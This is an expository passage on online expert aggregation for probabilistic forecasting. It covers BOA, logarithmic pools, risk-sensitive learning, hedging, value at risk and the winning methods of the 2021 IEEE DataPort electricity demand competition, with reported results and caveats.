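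The best expert overall, a volatility model that allows for extreme price moves, was clearly ahead in the lower part of the distribution, but in the upper part the equal-weight average beat every expert. BOA learned to give the volatility model most of the weight in the lower part and kept its weights close to equal in the upper part. This took time, and in the first year the volatility model alone beat all the combinations.

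Allowing the weights to vary more freely did not always improve the combined forecast. When Berrisch and Ziel estimated separate weights by an unconstrained regression on the latest 30 days, the CRPS was 3.48 worse than the equal-weight average's. Exponential smoothing on its own was only 2.10 worse than the equal-weight average.

In the later paper *Multivariate Probabilistic CRPS Learning with an Application to Day-Ahead Electricity Prices*, Berrisch and Ziel (2023) forecast electricity prices for all 24 hours of the next day. They let the weights depend on the hour as well as the probability level, and smooth them across both. This method had a significantly lower CRPS than equal weights.

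### Learning weights for a logarithmic pool

Many forecasters of events use the *log loss*, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability they gave to what happened. The logarithmic pool guarantees the largest improvement in log loss over trusting an expert at random. If two experts give an event probabilities of 0.1% and 50%, the logarithmic pool's loss is 0.32 below their average loss whether or not the event happens. The linear pool's loss is 2.42 below the average if the event happens, but only 0.06 below if it does not. For the CRPS, the linear pool guarantees the largest improvement.

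Learning the weights of a logarithmic pool is difficult because the log loss has no upper limit. Suppose there are $T$ rounds, and in the first the forecaster gives expert 1 a weight of at least one half. Expert 1 then gives a probability of $e^{-T}$ to the outcome that occurs, and expert 2 gives it one half. The logarithmic pool multiplies probabilities, so its probability is at most about $e^{-T/2}$ and its loss is at least about $T/2$, while expert 2 loses only 0.69. Even if the forecaster loses nothing more, its regret per round after $T$ rounds is near one half or higher if expert 2 is perfect from then on. This can happen to any rule that sets the weights before seeing the forecasts. A linear pool avoids the problem because one reasonable expert is enough to keep its probability well above zero.

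Neyman and Roughgarden remove the difficulty by assuming that every expert is calibrated. An adversary sees the weights and chooses the joint distribution from which the forecasts and the outcome are drawn. The only restriction is that whenever an expert gives an outcome some probability, that outcome must occur with that probability. The adversary can still make an expert give an outcome a probability of $e^{-T}$, but the resulting loss of about $T/2$ then occurs only with probability $e^{-T}$. More generally, with $n$ possible outcomes, the chance that a calibrated expert gave the actual outcome a probability of $e^{-c}$ or less is at most $ne^{-c}$.

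Their algorithm starts with equal weights. After each round it computes how the log loss would have changed with each weight, and shifts the weights in the direction that would have lowered the loss. The step size is of order $1/(\sqrt T\,\ln T)$. An expert with a very small weight can still cause a large regret by knowing much more than the others, but the update then raises that expert's weight. The proof uses this to show that such regret can't keep recurring. For $m$ experts, the expected regret towards the best fixed weights in hindsight is at most of order

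$$m^{(3-\alpha)/2}\,n\,\sqrt T\,\ln T,$$

where $\alpha$ is a parameter between 0 and one half. The regret per round therefore shrinks to zero, which no algorithm can guarantee without a restriction on the adversary.

The result shows that learning is possible, but the bound is too large to be a useful guarantee for a real forecast. With two experts, two outcomes and 10,000 rounds, the constants given in the proof make it more than one million. The bound also grows faster with the number of experts than the earlier bounds do. Going from 28 to 280 experts multiplies it by at least 17, compared with 1.3 for exponential weights.

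The same rate holds when the experts aren't perfectly calibrated, as long as none of them ever understates the probability of an outcome by more than a constant factor. An expert can say 0.1% when the true chance is 1%, but can't rule out something that then happens. Neyman and Roughgarden point to evidence that modern neural networks are often well calibrated after training on log loss. That evidence is less reassuring for a forecaster who expects conditions to change, because a model that is calibrated on familiar data can be badly overconfident after the change.

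## Can the aggregate be made cautious about losses?

Regret compares total losses, so one large loss counts the same as many small ones that add up to it. The first section compared a forecaster who misses by 10 every day with one who misses by 5 on nine days and by 50 on the tenth. If the last miss is 55 instead, both have a total absolute error of 100, and regret does not favor the steady one.

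Learning from past losses makes the problem worse here. After nine days the forecasters' total losses are 90 and 45, so exponential weights with a learning rate of 0.05 put 90% of the weight on the second forecaster just before its bad day. If both forecasts are too low on day ten, the aggregate misses by about 51.

### Penalising variability

Investors often judge a strategy by its *Sharpe ratio*, the average return divided by the standard deviation of the returns. Another common score is the average return minus the standard deviation, called the *mean-variance* criterion even though it doesn't use the variance. Even-Dar, Kearns and Wortman proved in *Risk-Sensitive Online Learning* that no algorithm can guarantee that its score will approach the best expert's on either measure, even with only two experts. In the usual theory, algorithms can guarantee this for average loss.

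Their example for the Sharpe ratio has three periods of equal length, with these returns per round:

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Sharpe ratio after period 2 | Sharpe ratio after period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 5% | 1% | 5% | 1.5 | 1.94 |
| Expert 2 | 1.1% | 0.9% | 5% | 10 | 1.24 |

If an algorithm's average return by the end of period 2 is 1.2% or more, its returns must have varied, because nobody could earn more than 1% in period 2. Its Sharpe ratio is then at most 6, compared with 10 for expert 2. If the average is below 1.2%, the jump to the 5% that everyone earns in period 3 counts as variability, so the algorithm's final Sharpe ratio is at most about 1.38, compared with 1.94 for expert 1. The algorithm therefore falls at least 29% short at one of the two dates, even if it knows all the returns in advance.

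The cause is that switching between stocks can itself add variability. An investor who cares only about returns can move everything into a better stock and earn what that stock earns from then on. For an investor who also cares about variability, earlier returns still matter, because if they were much higher or lower than the new stock's, the investor's record becomes more variable than the stock's own.

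In the mean-variance example, expert 1 earns 2 or 0 with equal probability in the first half and always earns 1 in the second. Expert 2 always earns 0.25. At halftime expert 1 has a score of about 0, because its mean and standard deviation are both about 1, while expert 2 has 0.25. By the end, expert 1 leads with 0.29. An algorithm that follows expert 2 in the first half and expert 1 in the second has a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of 0.375, so it scores only 0.25. Putting a little weight on expert 1 early on raises the final score but lowers the score at halftime. The best compromise leaves a shortfall of about 0.011 at one of the two dates. This shortfall is small, but it doesn't shrink as the halves get longer.

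Even-Dar and colleagues also show that two weaker goals are attainable. One uses Prod, a rule that multiplies each weight by one plus the learning rate times the expert's reward. If rewards lie between −0.1 and 0.1 and the learning rate is 1, then for every expert, apart from a term that shrinks like $1/t$,

$$1.11\,\bar r_A-0.466\,V_A\ \ge\ 0.91\,\bar r_i-0.533\,V_i,$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward and $V$ the variance, for the aggregate $A$ and the expert $i$. The coefficients differ on the two sides, so a gap can remain forever. If an expert earns 0.1% a day with a standard deviation of 1%, an aggregate with the same variance might earn only 0.081% a day. The penalty is also mild, because the variance in this case is a tenth of the average reward while the standard deviation is ten times the average reward.

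Under the other goal, only the recent past counts. In each round, the forecaster compares each expert's reward with that expert's average over a recent window, subtracts the square of the difference from the reward, and passes the result to an ordinary rule such as exponential weights. The regret per round then shrinks to zero if the window is short compared with $\sqrt T$. A switch still carries a penalty, but only until it drops out of the window.

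These cautious rules did poorly in a replay on 469 S&P 500 stocks over 1,632 trading days, from January 1999 to June 2005. Prod and the rule with the window both did worse than an equal split among the stocks, as did two ordinary rules. These are corrected results, because the version published in 2006 greatly overstated the performance of two of the rules. Three of the rules did better with a negative learning rate, which moves weight towards stocks that have done badly, perhaps because winners tended to fall back. The replay left out trading costs. It also left out all companies that dropped out of the index, although an investor in 1999 could not have known which ones would.

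### Counting large losses more heavily

Guarantees are easier to obtain if caution means avoiding large losses instead of variability. Cabrera Pacheco, Derr and Williamson (2025), in *Aggregating Algorithm and Axiomatic Loss Aggregation*, ask how a learner could reasonably combine losses into a total. (A first version appeared in 2024 as *An Axiomatic Approach to Loss Aggregation and an Adapted Aggregating Algorithm*.) They require that the total change smoothly with each loss, rise when any loss rises, not depend on how the learner groups the losses, and equal zero if all losses are zero. Every total that meets these requirements has the form

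$$u^{-1}\Big(\sum_t u(\ell_t)\Big)$$

for some continuous, increasing function $u$ with $u(0)=0$. The ordinary sum has $u(x)=x$. A convex $u$ expresses aversion to extreme losses, and a concave one a willingness to take risks. With $u(x)=x^2$, the two forecasters from the start of this section have totals of 31.6 and 57.0 instead of 100 each, so the steady one is clearly better.

To compete with the best expert on such a total, the forecaster runs the usual algorithm on the transformed losses $u(\ell)$. If the transformed loss is mixable at rate $\eta$, the constant bound survives:

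$$\sum_t u(\hat\ell_t)\ \le\ \sum_t u(\ell_{i,t})+\frac{\ln N}{\eta},$$

where $\hat\ell_t$ is the aggregate's loss. There is no switching cost, because a loss of 55 adds the same amount to the sum whatever came before it.

The guarantee depends on the choice of $u$. Absolute error is not mixable, but squaring it gives squared error, which is mixable, so here more caution improves the bound. Taking the square root of the squared error has the opposite effect. Cabrera Pacheco and colleagues acknowledge that this approach can also be described as an ordinary sum of a different loss. Choosing an attitude to risk then amounts to choosing the loss function.

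This kind of caution takes effect only after a disaster. After nine days in the opening example, the sums of squared errors are 900 and 225, so the second forecaster has an even larger relative lead than under absolute error. The second forecaster falls behind only after the bad day, when the sums become 1,000 and 3,250.

### Hedging currency positions

The *Weak Aggregating Algorithm* (WAA) is exponential weights with a learning rate that falls as $1/\sqrt t$. It works with any convex loss of bounded range $L$, mixable or not, and its regret is at most $L\sqrt{T\ln N}$. *Online Portfolio Hedging with the Weak Aggregating Algorithm* (Al-baghdadi, Kalnishkan and colleagues, 2022) applies it to a currency market maker, a firm that takes the other side of its clients' trades. If clients mostly sell euros, the firm is left holding euros and loses money when the euro falls. The firm can hedge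 by selling some of its euros.

Each expert hedges a certain fraction of the position once the position exceeds a limit, and shifts that limit with the recent price trend. The 100 experts for each currency pair differ in their limits, their fractions and the length of the trend window, which sets their speed of reaction. If $P$ is the profit in one round, the loss is

$$-\frac{u\,P+v\,\min(P,0)}{u+v}.$$

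Here $u$ and $v$ are fixed numbers. With $v=0$ this is lost profit, with $u=v$ a loss counts twice as much as an equal gain, and with $u=0$ gains don't count at all. Al-baghdadi and colleagues also tried discounting, which reduces the influence of past losses by up to 20% each round.

They replayed hourly data from February 2014 to June 2017. The table gives the total profit and, after the slash, the largest *drawdown* (fall from an earlier peak in profit), both in millions. The two middle columns use no discounting, and the last column shows the setting, out of 35, with the best ratio of profit to drawdown.

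| Currency pair | No hedging | WAA, ordinary loss | WAA, losses count double | WAA, best setting in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euro/dollar | 1.90 / 1.50 | 0.84 / 1.40 | 0.44 / 0.46 | 2.10 / 0.58 |
| Pound/dollar | −0.04 / 3.70 | 0.19 / 1.80 | 1.30 / 0.60 | 1.10 / 0.39 |
| Euro/pound | 1.50 / 0.73 | 1.50 / 0.50 | 1.60 / 0.42 | 1.60 / 0.42 |

Counting losses double reduced the drawdown for all three pairs, although it also removed most of the profit for euro/dollar. The figures in the last column are too optimistic, because the best settings differ between pairs and a firm in 2014 would not have known which to use. The best choice for euro/dollar was to ignore gains and discount by 10% a round, which gave a ratio of 3.63. The same choice gave 0.54 for pound/dollar, compared with 2.86 for the best setting. The profits also exclude the cost of placing the hedges, which could be substantial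 when the hedge can change every hour.

### Forecasting value at risk

A bank may want to know the loss it will rarely exceed. If a stock's one-day *value at risk* at the 95% level is 2%, the stock should lose more than 2% on one day in twenty. Value at risk is the 5% quantile of the returns with the sign reversed, so the pinball loss is the natural score. Because the experts already forecast a cautious quantity, the aggregate can minimise ordinary regret.

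*Prediction with Expert Advice for Value at Risk* (Dzhamtyrova and Kalnishkan) tested the WAA with two pools of experts on the daily returns of Walmart, Apple and the advertising company WPP from 2011 to 2018, using the first 500 days for preparation. One pool had thirteen experts that assumed normally distributed returns, each with a different fixed standard deviation between 0 and 3%. The other had four standard models that estimate risk from the latest 500 days. At both the 95% and the 99% level, the aggregate's total loss was never more than 2.5% above that of the best expert in its pool, and for WPP it was sometimes slightly lower.

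They also tested whether losses exceeded the forecast as often as they should, and whether these breaches clustered. The aggregate of the thirteen simple experts was the only method that passed every test, once narrowly (p = 0.054). However, GARCH, a standard model in which volatility depends on recent returns and recent volatility, had a lower pinball loss than the aggregate in five of the six cases, though it failed for one stock at one level.

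The aggregate of the four standard models had 24 breaches at the 99% level for both Walmart and WPP, when about 15 were expected. All four models understated the risk in these cases, and a weighted average of their forecasts can't be more cautious than the most cautious of them.

### Combining stock portfolios

*Expert Aggregation for Financial Forecasting* (Remlinger, Alasseur and colleagues, 2021) applied BOA to thirteen machine-learning models that forecast US stocks' returns for the next month. Each model defines a *long-short portfolio*, which buys the 10% of stocks with the highest forecasts and bets against the 10% with the lowest. BOA weighted the portfolios by how close their returns came to those of the best possible portfolio, with no explicit penalty for risk. The test period ran from 1987 to 2016.

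| Portfolio | Annual return | Sharpe ratio | Worst month | Largest drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single expert in hindsight | 50% | 2.74 | −16% | 17% |
| Equal-weight average | 36% | 2.56 | −18% | 24% |
| BOA | 49% | 2.77 | −8% | 8% |
| Best fixed mixture in hindsight | 50% | 2.92 | −7% | 7% |

BOA's Sharpe ratio is nearly the same as the best expert's. Its milder worst month is more striking, but that is one month out of 360 and is weak evidence about the next crisis. BOA's advantage over equal weights also depends on company size. Among the 1,000 largest companies, BOA had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95 and the equal-weight average 0.82, but among the 1,000 smallest, the equal-weight average had 3.07 and BOA 2.59.

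These are again replay results before trading costs, whereas the M6 competition, covered in a later section, involved live investment decisions. BOA's portfolio turned over 123% a month. If each trade cost half a percent of its value, that would take about 7 percentage points off the annual return. Small stocks often cost more to trade, and the large stocks cost less but returned only 13% a year.

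Remlinger and colleagues later added twenty variants of the two most useful experts, which raised the Sharpe ratio to 2.82 for BOA and 2.79 for equal weights. They had identified these two experts using the test period itself, so the improvement partly reflects hindsight.

### Protecting a forecast already in use

Caution can also mean not doing much worse than a forecast that people already rely on. Unequal starting weights can guarantee this. If expert $i$ starts with weight $q_i$ instead of $1/N$, the bound on regret relative to that expert for a mixable loss is $\ln(1/q_i)/\eta$. For squared error on $[0,1]$ and 28 experts, giving a trusted forecaster 99% of the starting weight lowers the bound for that forecaster from 1.67 to 0.005, but raises it to 3.95 for each of the others.

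*Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (Kim, Byun and colleagues, 2026) sets the starting weights from data. Its base forecaster is *frozen*, meaning its users can't retrain it, perhaps because another organisation runs it. The method combines three experts: the unchanged base forecast, a static corrector and an online corrector. The static corrector is a small network trained once on the base forecaster's errors on the training data, with a cap on how far it can move the forecast. The online corrector starts from more recent errors and keeps learning as outcomes arrive.

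A "gate" sets the weights. In each round, it

1. stores the three forecasts as issued;
2. scores stored forecasts by squared error once their whole forecast horizon has passed;
3. divides these losses by the base model's average loss on earlier data, so that one learning rate suits every series;
4. updates the weights with exponential weights.

Before the test starts, the gate runs through these steps on earlier data that the correctors did not learn from, so a corrector that does badly there starts the test with almost no weight. This "warm start" matters because the first losses arrive late. In one test on exchange rates, the online corrector alone raised the mean squared error by 65%. A gate that started with equal weights on the corrector and the base forecast was still 5.8% worse than the base forecast, because no losses arrived for the first 96 steps. With the warm start, the gate matched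 the base forecast.

Kim and colleagues replayed seven public datasets with four base models, two of them large pre-trained models, and forecast 96 steps ahead. Averaged over the 28 pairs of dataset and model, the gate with all three experts lowered the mean squared error by 3.99%. The largest improvement was 11.5%. In the worst pair, the error rose by 0.15% on average over five runs, and the worst single run was 0.46% above the base model. The equal-weight average of the three experts lowered the error by 1.54% on average and raised it by 9.06% in the worst pair.

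On these datasets, the static corrector alone was even safer. It improved all 28 pairs, by 2.24% on average, and did not differ significantly from the gate in a rank test. The gate did better mainly where the pattern of errors changed over time.

These figures were measured and do not follow from the regret bound. Kim and colleagues used a fixed learning rate instead of the theoretical one, and the largest possible error was unknown. The comparison also covers whole test periods, so a small worst case does not rule out very poor results on a single day.

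### When outcomes arrive late and change

The same study included a harder test, on the day-ahead load forecasts that European grid operators publish. Kim and colleagues chose seven of 36 zones by the quality of their data. Operators publish a provisional figure for the actual load within about an hour and a settled figure up to three months later. The table gives the percentage change in mean squared error relative to the operator's forecast. In the first three columns, learning and scoring both use the provisional load.

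| Zone | Static corrector alone | Online corrector alone | Gate | Gate, scored on settled load | Gate, learning from settled load 30 days late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | −41.1 | −57.5 | −57.3 | −53.2 | −46.9 |
| Germany | −25.1 | −20.5 | −25.0 | −25.0 | −43.7 |
| Italy | −9.8 | +48.2 | −10.1 | +6.2 | −50.2 |
| Portugal | −2.8 | +1.1 | −2.4 | −0.1 | −9.2 |
| Denmark | +1.0 | +84.9 | −0.5 | +0.4 | −11.2 |
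| Croatia | +0.1 | +35.2 | −0.3 | −0.6 | −15.7 |
| Belgium | +0.5 | +20.6 | −0.1 | +0.2 | −6.5 |

On the provisional load, the gate improved the forecast in every zone, by 13.7% on average, and its worst single run was 0.37% worse than the operator's forecast. In Hungary, where the operator's forecast was poor, the gate gave nearly all the weight to the online corrector. In Denmark, where the operator's forecast was very accurate, the base forecast kept 64% of the weight on average.

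The protection failed in three zones when Kim and colleagues scored the same forecasts on the settled load. The revision to the load shifts every expert's error in the same direction, and averaging cannot cancel an error that all the experts share. In Italy, where the original and settled loads differed by 9.4% on average, a 10.1% improvement became a 6.2% deterioration. Learning from the settled load restored the gains in all seven zones, even with a 30-day delay.

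A simpler remedy would be to multiply the operator's forecast by the usual ratio of settled to provisional load. In Italy this reduced the error by 81.8%, more than the gate did. But in Denmark, where the ratio had changed, it increased the error by 66%.

Adding a good expert can also remove the protection. A simple correction that adds the average of recent errors to the operator's forecast reduced the error by an average of 18.1% across the zones, compared with 13.7% for the gate. When Kim and colleagues added the correction to the gate as a fourth expert, the gate's average improvement rose to 20.9%, but its forecast for Denmark became 5.0% worse than the operator's. The correction had done well there during the warm start, so it began with 60% of the weight, which the gate could not reduce until the first outcomes arrived. When settled outcomes arrived 30 days late, the same addition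 made the forecast for Belgium 16.0% worse.

The largest failure was in forecasting exchange rates 192 steps ahead, where the error rose by 23.0% on average. The correctors had little data to learn from, and in four of five runs the warm start gave more than 96% of the weight to the online corrector, which then did badly. In another test, the added expert learned so quickly that its past losses no longer reflected how well it was currently forecasting, and on one dataset the aggregate did worse than each of its four experts.

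Kim and colleagues used these failures to derive three conditions for using the gate. The experts should change little while outcomes are pending, the warm start should have enough earlier data, and the gate should learn from the same version of the outcome that will later be used to evaluate it. They derived these conditions from the same data they used to evaluate the gate, so only new data can show whether meeting them is enough to keep the losses small.

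## What decided the post-COVID electricity competition?

The 2021 IEEE DataPort competition is the clearest competition test of running the same forecaster under several settings in parallel. The winners ran four models at seven speeds of adaptation and combined them with ML-Poly. Most of their accuracy came from fast adaptation. Aggregation had only slightly lower error than the best single expert, but with it the winners didn't have to know which expert was best.

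### The contest

Farrokhabadi, Browell and colleagues, who ran the competition, describe it in *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting Competition* (2022). Entrants forecast the hourly load of a metropolitan area that uses 1.1 gigawatts on average, roughly the demand of a million people in a Western country. Each day the organisers released data up to 8 a.m., and entrants had about a day to forecast each hour of the next day, 16 to 40 hours ahead. The score was the mean absolute error over 30 days. Entrants had almost four years of earlier load and weather data. The organisers did not disclose the location and banned all other data, so nobody could use a holiday calendar or an index of lockdown restrictions.

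Teams forecast the 30 days from 18 January to 16 February 2021 after the fact, submitting their forecasts between 15 March and 13 April. The organisers released the outcomes one day at a time, so entrants could not tune their methods to outcomes they had yet to forecast.

There were 239 registrations, and 20 teams finished. The benchmark repeated the load of the most recent complete day of the same type (weekday, Saturday or Sunday). Only half of the finishers beat it, according to the leaderboard published by Farrokhabadi, in *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting*:

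| Place | Team | Mean absolute error (megawatts) | Improvement on benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | De Vilmarest and Goude | 10.84 | 30.1% |
| 2 | Peng | 11.85 | 23.6% |
| 3 | Ziel | 11.89 | 23.4% |
| 4 | Oh, Park and colleagues | 12.28 | 20.9% |
| 5 | Name withheld | 12.32 | 20.6% |
| 6 | Name withheld | 13.95 | 10.1% |
| | Benchmark | 15.52 | |

The teams in first, third and fourth place all combined large pools of models and let recent performance influence the combination. But combining forecasts did not guarantee success. Stratigakos's entry, described in *Demand Forecasting with combination of experts*, came twelfth with an error of 15.63 megawatts, slightly worse than the benchmark.

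### Four models at seven speeds

The winners describe a simplified version of their method in de Vilmarest and Goude (2021), in *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition*. It has five steps:

1. Correct the weather forecasts. In 2020 the temperature forecasts supplied with the data missed by 3.00°C on average, and a regression that used their recent errors reduced this to 1.69°C.
2. Train four models on data from before 2020, separately for each hour of the day. One is an autoregressive model, which uses only past loads. The others are a linear regression, an additive model that sums smooth effects, and a small neural network.
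3. Run each model under seven adaptation settings, which gives 28 experts.
4. Adjust every expert for its errors over the last 24 available hours.
5. Combine the experts with ML-Poly, using separate weights for each hour. The weights start learning on 1 July 2020, about 200 days before the contest.

Most of the settings in step 3 use a Kalman filter. For the linear and autoregressive models, the filter updates the regression coefficients. For the additive model, it updates a multiplier on each effect, so the temperature effect, for example, can become weaker or stronger but its curve keeps the same shape. For the neural network, it updates only the last layer.

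With a single coefficient $\theta$ and input $x$, the update after an outcome $y$ is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\frac{P_tx_t}{\sigma^2+P_tx_t^2}\,(y_t-\theta_tx_t),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $P_t$ is the filter's uncertainty about the coefficient. Each outcome reduces $P$, and the assumed drift variance $Q$ then increases it again, so a large $Q$ keeps the filter fast. Suppose a frozen model forecasts 1,000 megawatts every day, the filter multiplies this by $\theta=1$, and the noise has a standard deviation of 20. The load then falls to 900. If the uncertainty about $\theta$ has a standard deviation of 0.01, the filter corrects a fifth of the error and forecasts 980 the next day. If it is 0.04, the filter corrects four fifths and forecasts 920.

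The seven settings are:

- *Offline*: the model stays as trained on data from before 2020.
- *Static*: $Q$ is zero, so the filter learns from every day but never discounts old ones.
- *Static break*: as above, with one large jump in uncertainty on 1 March 2020.
- *Dynamic*: each coefficient has its own constant drift, chosen on data from before 2020.
- *Dynamic break*: the dynamic setting with a jump in uncertainty on 1 March 2020.
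- *Dynamic big*: all coefficients have the same fast drift, chosen on data from 2020.
- *VIKING*: the filter estimates the variances as it goes.

VIKING stands for "variational Bayesian variance tracking", a method introduced by de Vilmarest and Wintenberger (2021), in *Viking*. In an ordinary Kalman filter, the user sets $Q$ and $\sigma^2$ in advance, whereas VIKING treats them as unknown too. In the contest version, the drift variance is $e^{b_t}$ and the noise variance is $e^{a_t}$, and both $a_t$ and $b_t$ can change a little each day. A run of large errors can then raise the estimated noise, the estimated drift or both. The exact update is too hard to compute, so VIKING uses the closest approximation in which the coefficient vector, $a_t$ and $b_t$ have independent normal distributions. The user still has to decide how quickly the variances may change.

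### What adaptation gained and what aggregation added

The table shows the mean absolute error of each expert over the 30 days, in megawatts.

| Setting | Linear | Additive | Neural network | Autoregressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | 22.8 | 22.7 | 16.7 | 14.6 |
| Static | 15.7 | 17.0 | 22.9 | 20.5 |
| Static break | 14.4 | 28.4 | 35.4 | 27.9 |
| Dynamic | 14.9 | 15.3 | 13.0 | 14.4 |
| Dynamic break | 13.6 | 14.3 | 12.3 | 16.2 |
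| Dynamic big | 11.2 | 12.4 | 12.4 | 14.3 |
| VIKING | 11.5 | 12.7 | 12.5 | 14.4 |
| ML-Poly over the seven settings | 11.4 | 11.7 | 11.9 | 14.4 |

ML-Poly over all 28 experts had an error of 10.9, compared with 11.2 for the best single expert. Within families, aggregation beat the best setting for the additive model and the neural network and did slightly worse for the other two. (In a second table, de Vilmarest and Goude give the best additive model's error as 12.7, which is VIKING's figure. The comparison here uses the 12.4 of the dynamic big setting.)

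Adaptation reduced the error much more than aggregation did. It halved the linear model's error, from 22.8 to 11.2 megawatts, and aggregation reduced the error by another 0.3. Even compared with the best offline expert, the autoregressive model, adaptation reduced the error by 3.4 megawatts. These figures understate the effect of adaptation, because the offline models also include the adjustment for the last 24 hours, which is a form of adaptation. That adjustment alone reduced the neural network's error by 57%.

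*Hierarchical transfer learning with applications for electricity load forecasting* (2021) reports that two of the top three teams used online expert aggregation, which it describes as a way to adapt to changing conditions. In the winning entry, however, most of the adaptation came from the individual experts rather than from the aggregation. The linear model with the dynamic big setting had a lower error than the runner-up's 11.85, so it would have won the contest on its own.

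However, nobody could have been sure of picking that expert in advance. The average error of the 28 experts was 16.9, and eleven of them did worse than the benchmark. De Vilmarest and Goude add that the dynamic big setting had not been the best on earlier data. A chart in de Vilmarest's doctoral thesis, *Modèles espace-état pour la prévision de séries temporelles* (2022), shows that the best single expert in the month before the contest was the additive model with VIKING. Its error in the contest was 12.7, which would have earned fifth place. Aggregation's error was 14% lower. The comparison is rough because the winners improved VIKING after the contest and the table uses the later version.

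VIKING also removes the need to choose a speed, and it came within 0.3 megawatts of the best setting in every family. ML-Poly over the seven settings, one of which was VIKING, did as well for the autoregressive model and better for the other three, by a full megawatt for the additive model. (In the later French replay by Wang and colleagues, VIKING was also less accurate than MELO.)

The winners' tables do not include an equal-weight average of the 28 experts, so they don't show how much the learned weights contributed. A later study suggests that the answer depends on the pool. De Vilmarest, Dumas and Thorey (2026), in *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models*, ran an additive model with VIKING on French load three times, each time with a different weather forecast. For forecasts 24 hours ahead, the root mean squared errors in megawatts were:

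| Method | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single weather forecast | 1,112 | 1,000 |
| Equal-weight average | 1,097 | 957 |
| BOA | 1,090 | 958 |

The plain average achieved about two thirds of BOA's gain in 2023 and all of it in 2024. But those three experts had similar errors, between 1,112 and 1,251 in 2023. In the competition pool, the worst expert had three times the error of the best, so equal weights would probably have hurt accuracy more there.

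### Deliberately high experts

The competition entry used 72 experts, including some that forecast quantiles. A Kalman filter produces a normal distribution for the load as well as a central forecast, so its quantiles can be calculated without an extra model. If the central forecast is 1,100 megawatts and the standard deviation is 15, the 60% quantile is 1,104, the 90% quantile is 1,119 and the 99% quantile is 1,135.

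Such high quantiles are poor forecasts by themselves, but they can offset an error the other experts share. Giving the 99% quantile a weight of 10% and the central forecast the other 90% raises the aggregate by 3.5 megawatts. ML-Poly can increase or remove that weight as the errors change.

The winners' starting set included three neural-network experts, all forecasting upper quantiles (60%, 90% and 99%). It also included an additive model that treated every day as a Saturday, an approach taken from earlier work on the French lockdown.

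### Choosing 18 experts out of 72

De Vilmarest and Goude found that using too many experts made the aggregate worse, so they selected a subset greedily, starting with an empty set and repeatedly adding the expert that most reduced the aggregate's error over the last month before the contest. The error fell sharply at first, as quite different experts joined, and then slowly rose.

One likely reason for the rise is that there were more weights to learn. ML-Poly's regret bound grows with the square root of the number of experts, so it doubles from 18 experts to 72. An expert that adds new information can improve the forecast enough to make up for this, but many of the late additions were further variants of models already in the set.

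Greedy selection tries 1,143 combinations on the same month of data to reach 18 experts, so some will look good by chance. It can also leave out an expert that becomes valuable later. The linear model with the dynamic big setting, the best single expert in the contest, was the 27th to join, so the starting set of 18 did not include it.

The selected set would still have done well if the winners had used it unchanged for all 30 days. Its error would have been 10.51 megawatts, compared with 10.9 for the simplified version, but the two pools differ in too many ways to credit the selection alone.

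### The cost of manual changes

The winners did not leave the set unchanged, and their actual error was 10.84. An appendix to their paper lists what they did:

- After a week they found a bug in two of the random-forest experts and replaced both with an autoregressive model.
- For 1 and 2 February they averaged the aggregate with the naive benchmark and with a random forest that had learned to combine all 72 experts. They dropped the benchmark after two days because it had made the forecasts worse.
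- For 5 February they lowered the forecast, by about 3.8% at midday, because the load had been unusual on that date in the three previous years.
- For Monday 8 February they used only the linear model with the dynamic big setting, which had been by far the best expert over the previous week and seemed especially good on Mondays.
- They returned to averaging the next day, removed the random forest because it had been doing harm, and brought it back for Sunday 14 February because it seemed good on Sundays.

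Together, these changes increased the error by 0.33 megawatts, about as much as aggregation had reduced it relative to the best single expert in the simplified version. The unchanged strategy would have done better even with the two faulty experts. The winners concluded that they "should have trusted the aggregation's robustness."

Most of the changes relied on very short records. A month contains only four or five Mondays, so an expert can easily look good on Mondays by luck. ML-Poly also reacts to recent losses, but it weighs them against more than half a year of earlier results. But the 10.51 comes from a single period, and the changes might have done more or less harm in another month. The winners report only the combined effect of the changes, so some of them may have helped.

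### Ziel's smoothed BOA

The third-placed entry also hedged over memory length, but with ordinary models that it re-estimated on windows of different lengths. Ziel (2022), in *Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Short-Term Load Forecasting*, describes the steps:

1. Clean the weather data.
2. Remove the effect of holidays from the load history. Ziel found likely holidays by looking at the data, then estimated their effects with a large regression. The size of each effect depended on the contrast between busy and quiet hours in the preceding week, because a holiday changes less when a lockdown has already made weekdays quiet.
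3. Train four types of model: exponential smoothing, autoregression, an additive model and the *lasso*, a linear regression with many inputs that sets most coefficients to zero. Each type used eight windows, from 28 to 1,123 days, and forecast either the load or its logarithm.
4. Select a few of these models and combine them with a smoothed version of BOA.

For step 4, Ziel added models one at a time, as the winners had done, and measured the aggregate's error over the last 60 days before the contest. The best set had only five members. Ziel (2021), in *Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting*, an earlier version of the paper, lists them:

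| Model | Forecasts | Window (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso | Logarithm of load | 1,122 |
| Lasso | Logarithm of load | 76 |
| Additive model | Logarithm of load | 209 |
| Lasso | Load | 1,122 |
| Exponential smoothing | Logarithm of load | 392 |

BOA then learns weights for each hour of the day, using absolute error and the gradient trick. Separate weights are useful if some models are better at night and others in the afternoon, but each hour supplies only one outcome a day. Ziel therefore smooths each expert's 24 weights $w$ across the day, in the same way that Berrisch and Ziel smoothed weights across quantile levels:

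$$\tilde w=B\,(B^\top B+\lambda D^\top D)^{-1}B^\top w.$$

The columns of $B$ are smooth curves that each cover part of the day, and $D$ takes the differences between the coefficients of neighbouring curves. A larger $\lambda$ makes the weights more alike across the day. Each day Ziel used the $\lambda$ with the lowest past error, counting errors from about the last 100 days most heavily. This produced strong smoothing in the first weeks, which makes sense when there are few outcomes to learn from. Later, the two models with the shortest windows had more weight for the last hour of the day than for the first.

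The weaker models were useful because their errors differed. When Ziel forecast the load for 1 February, the additive model tended to be too low and exponential smoothing too high, so the combination could correct bias in either direction. The winners' quantile experts served the same purpose.

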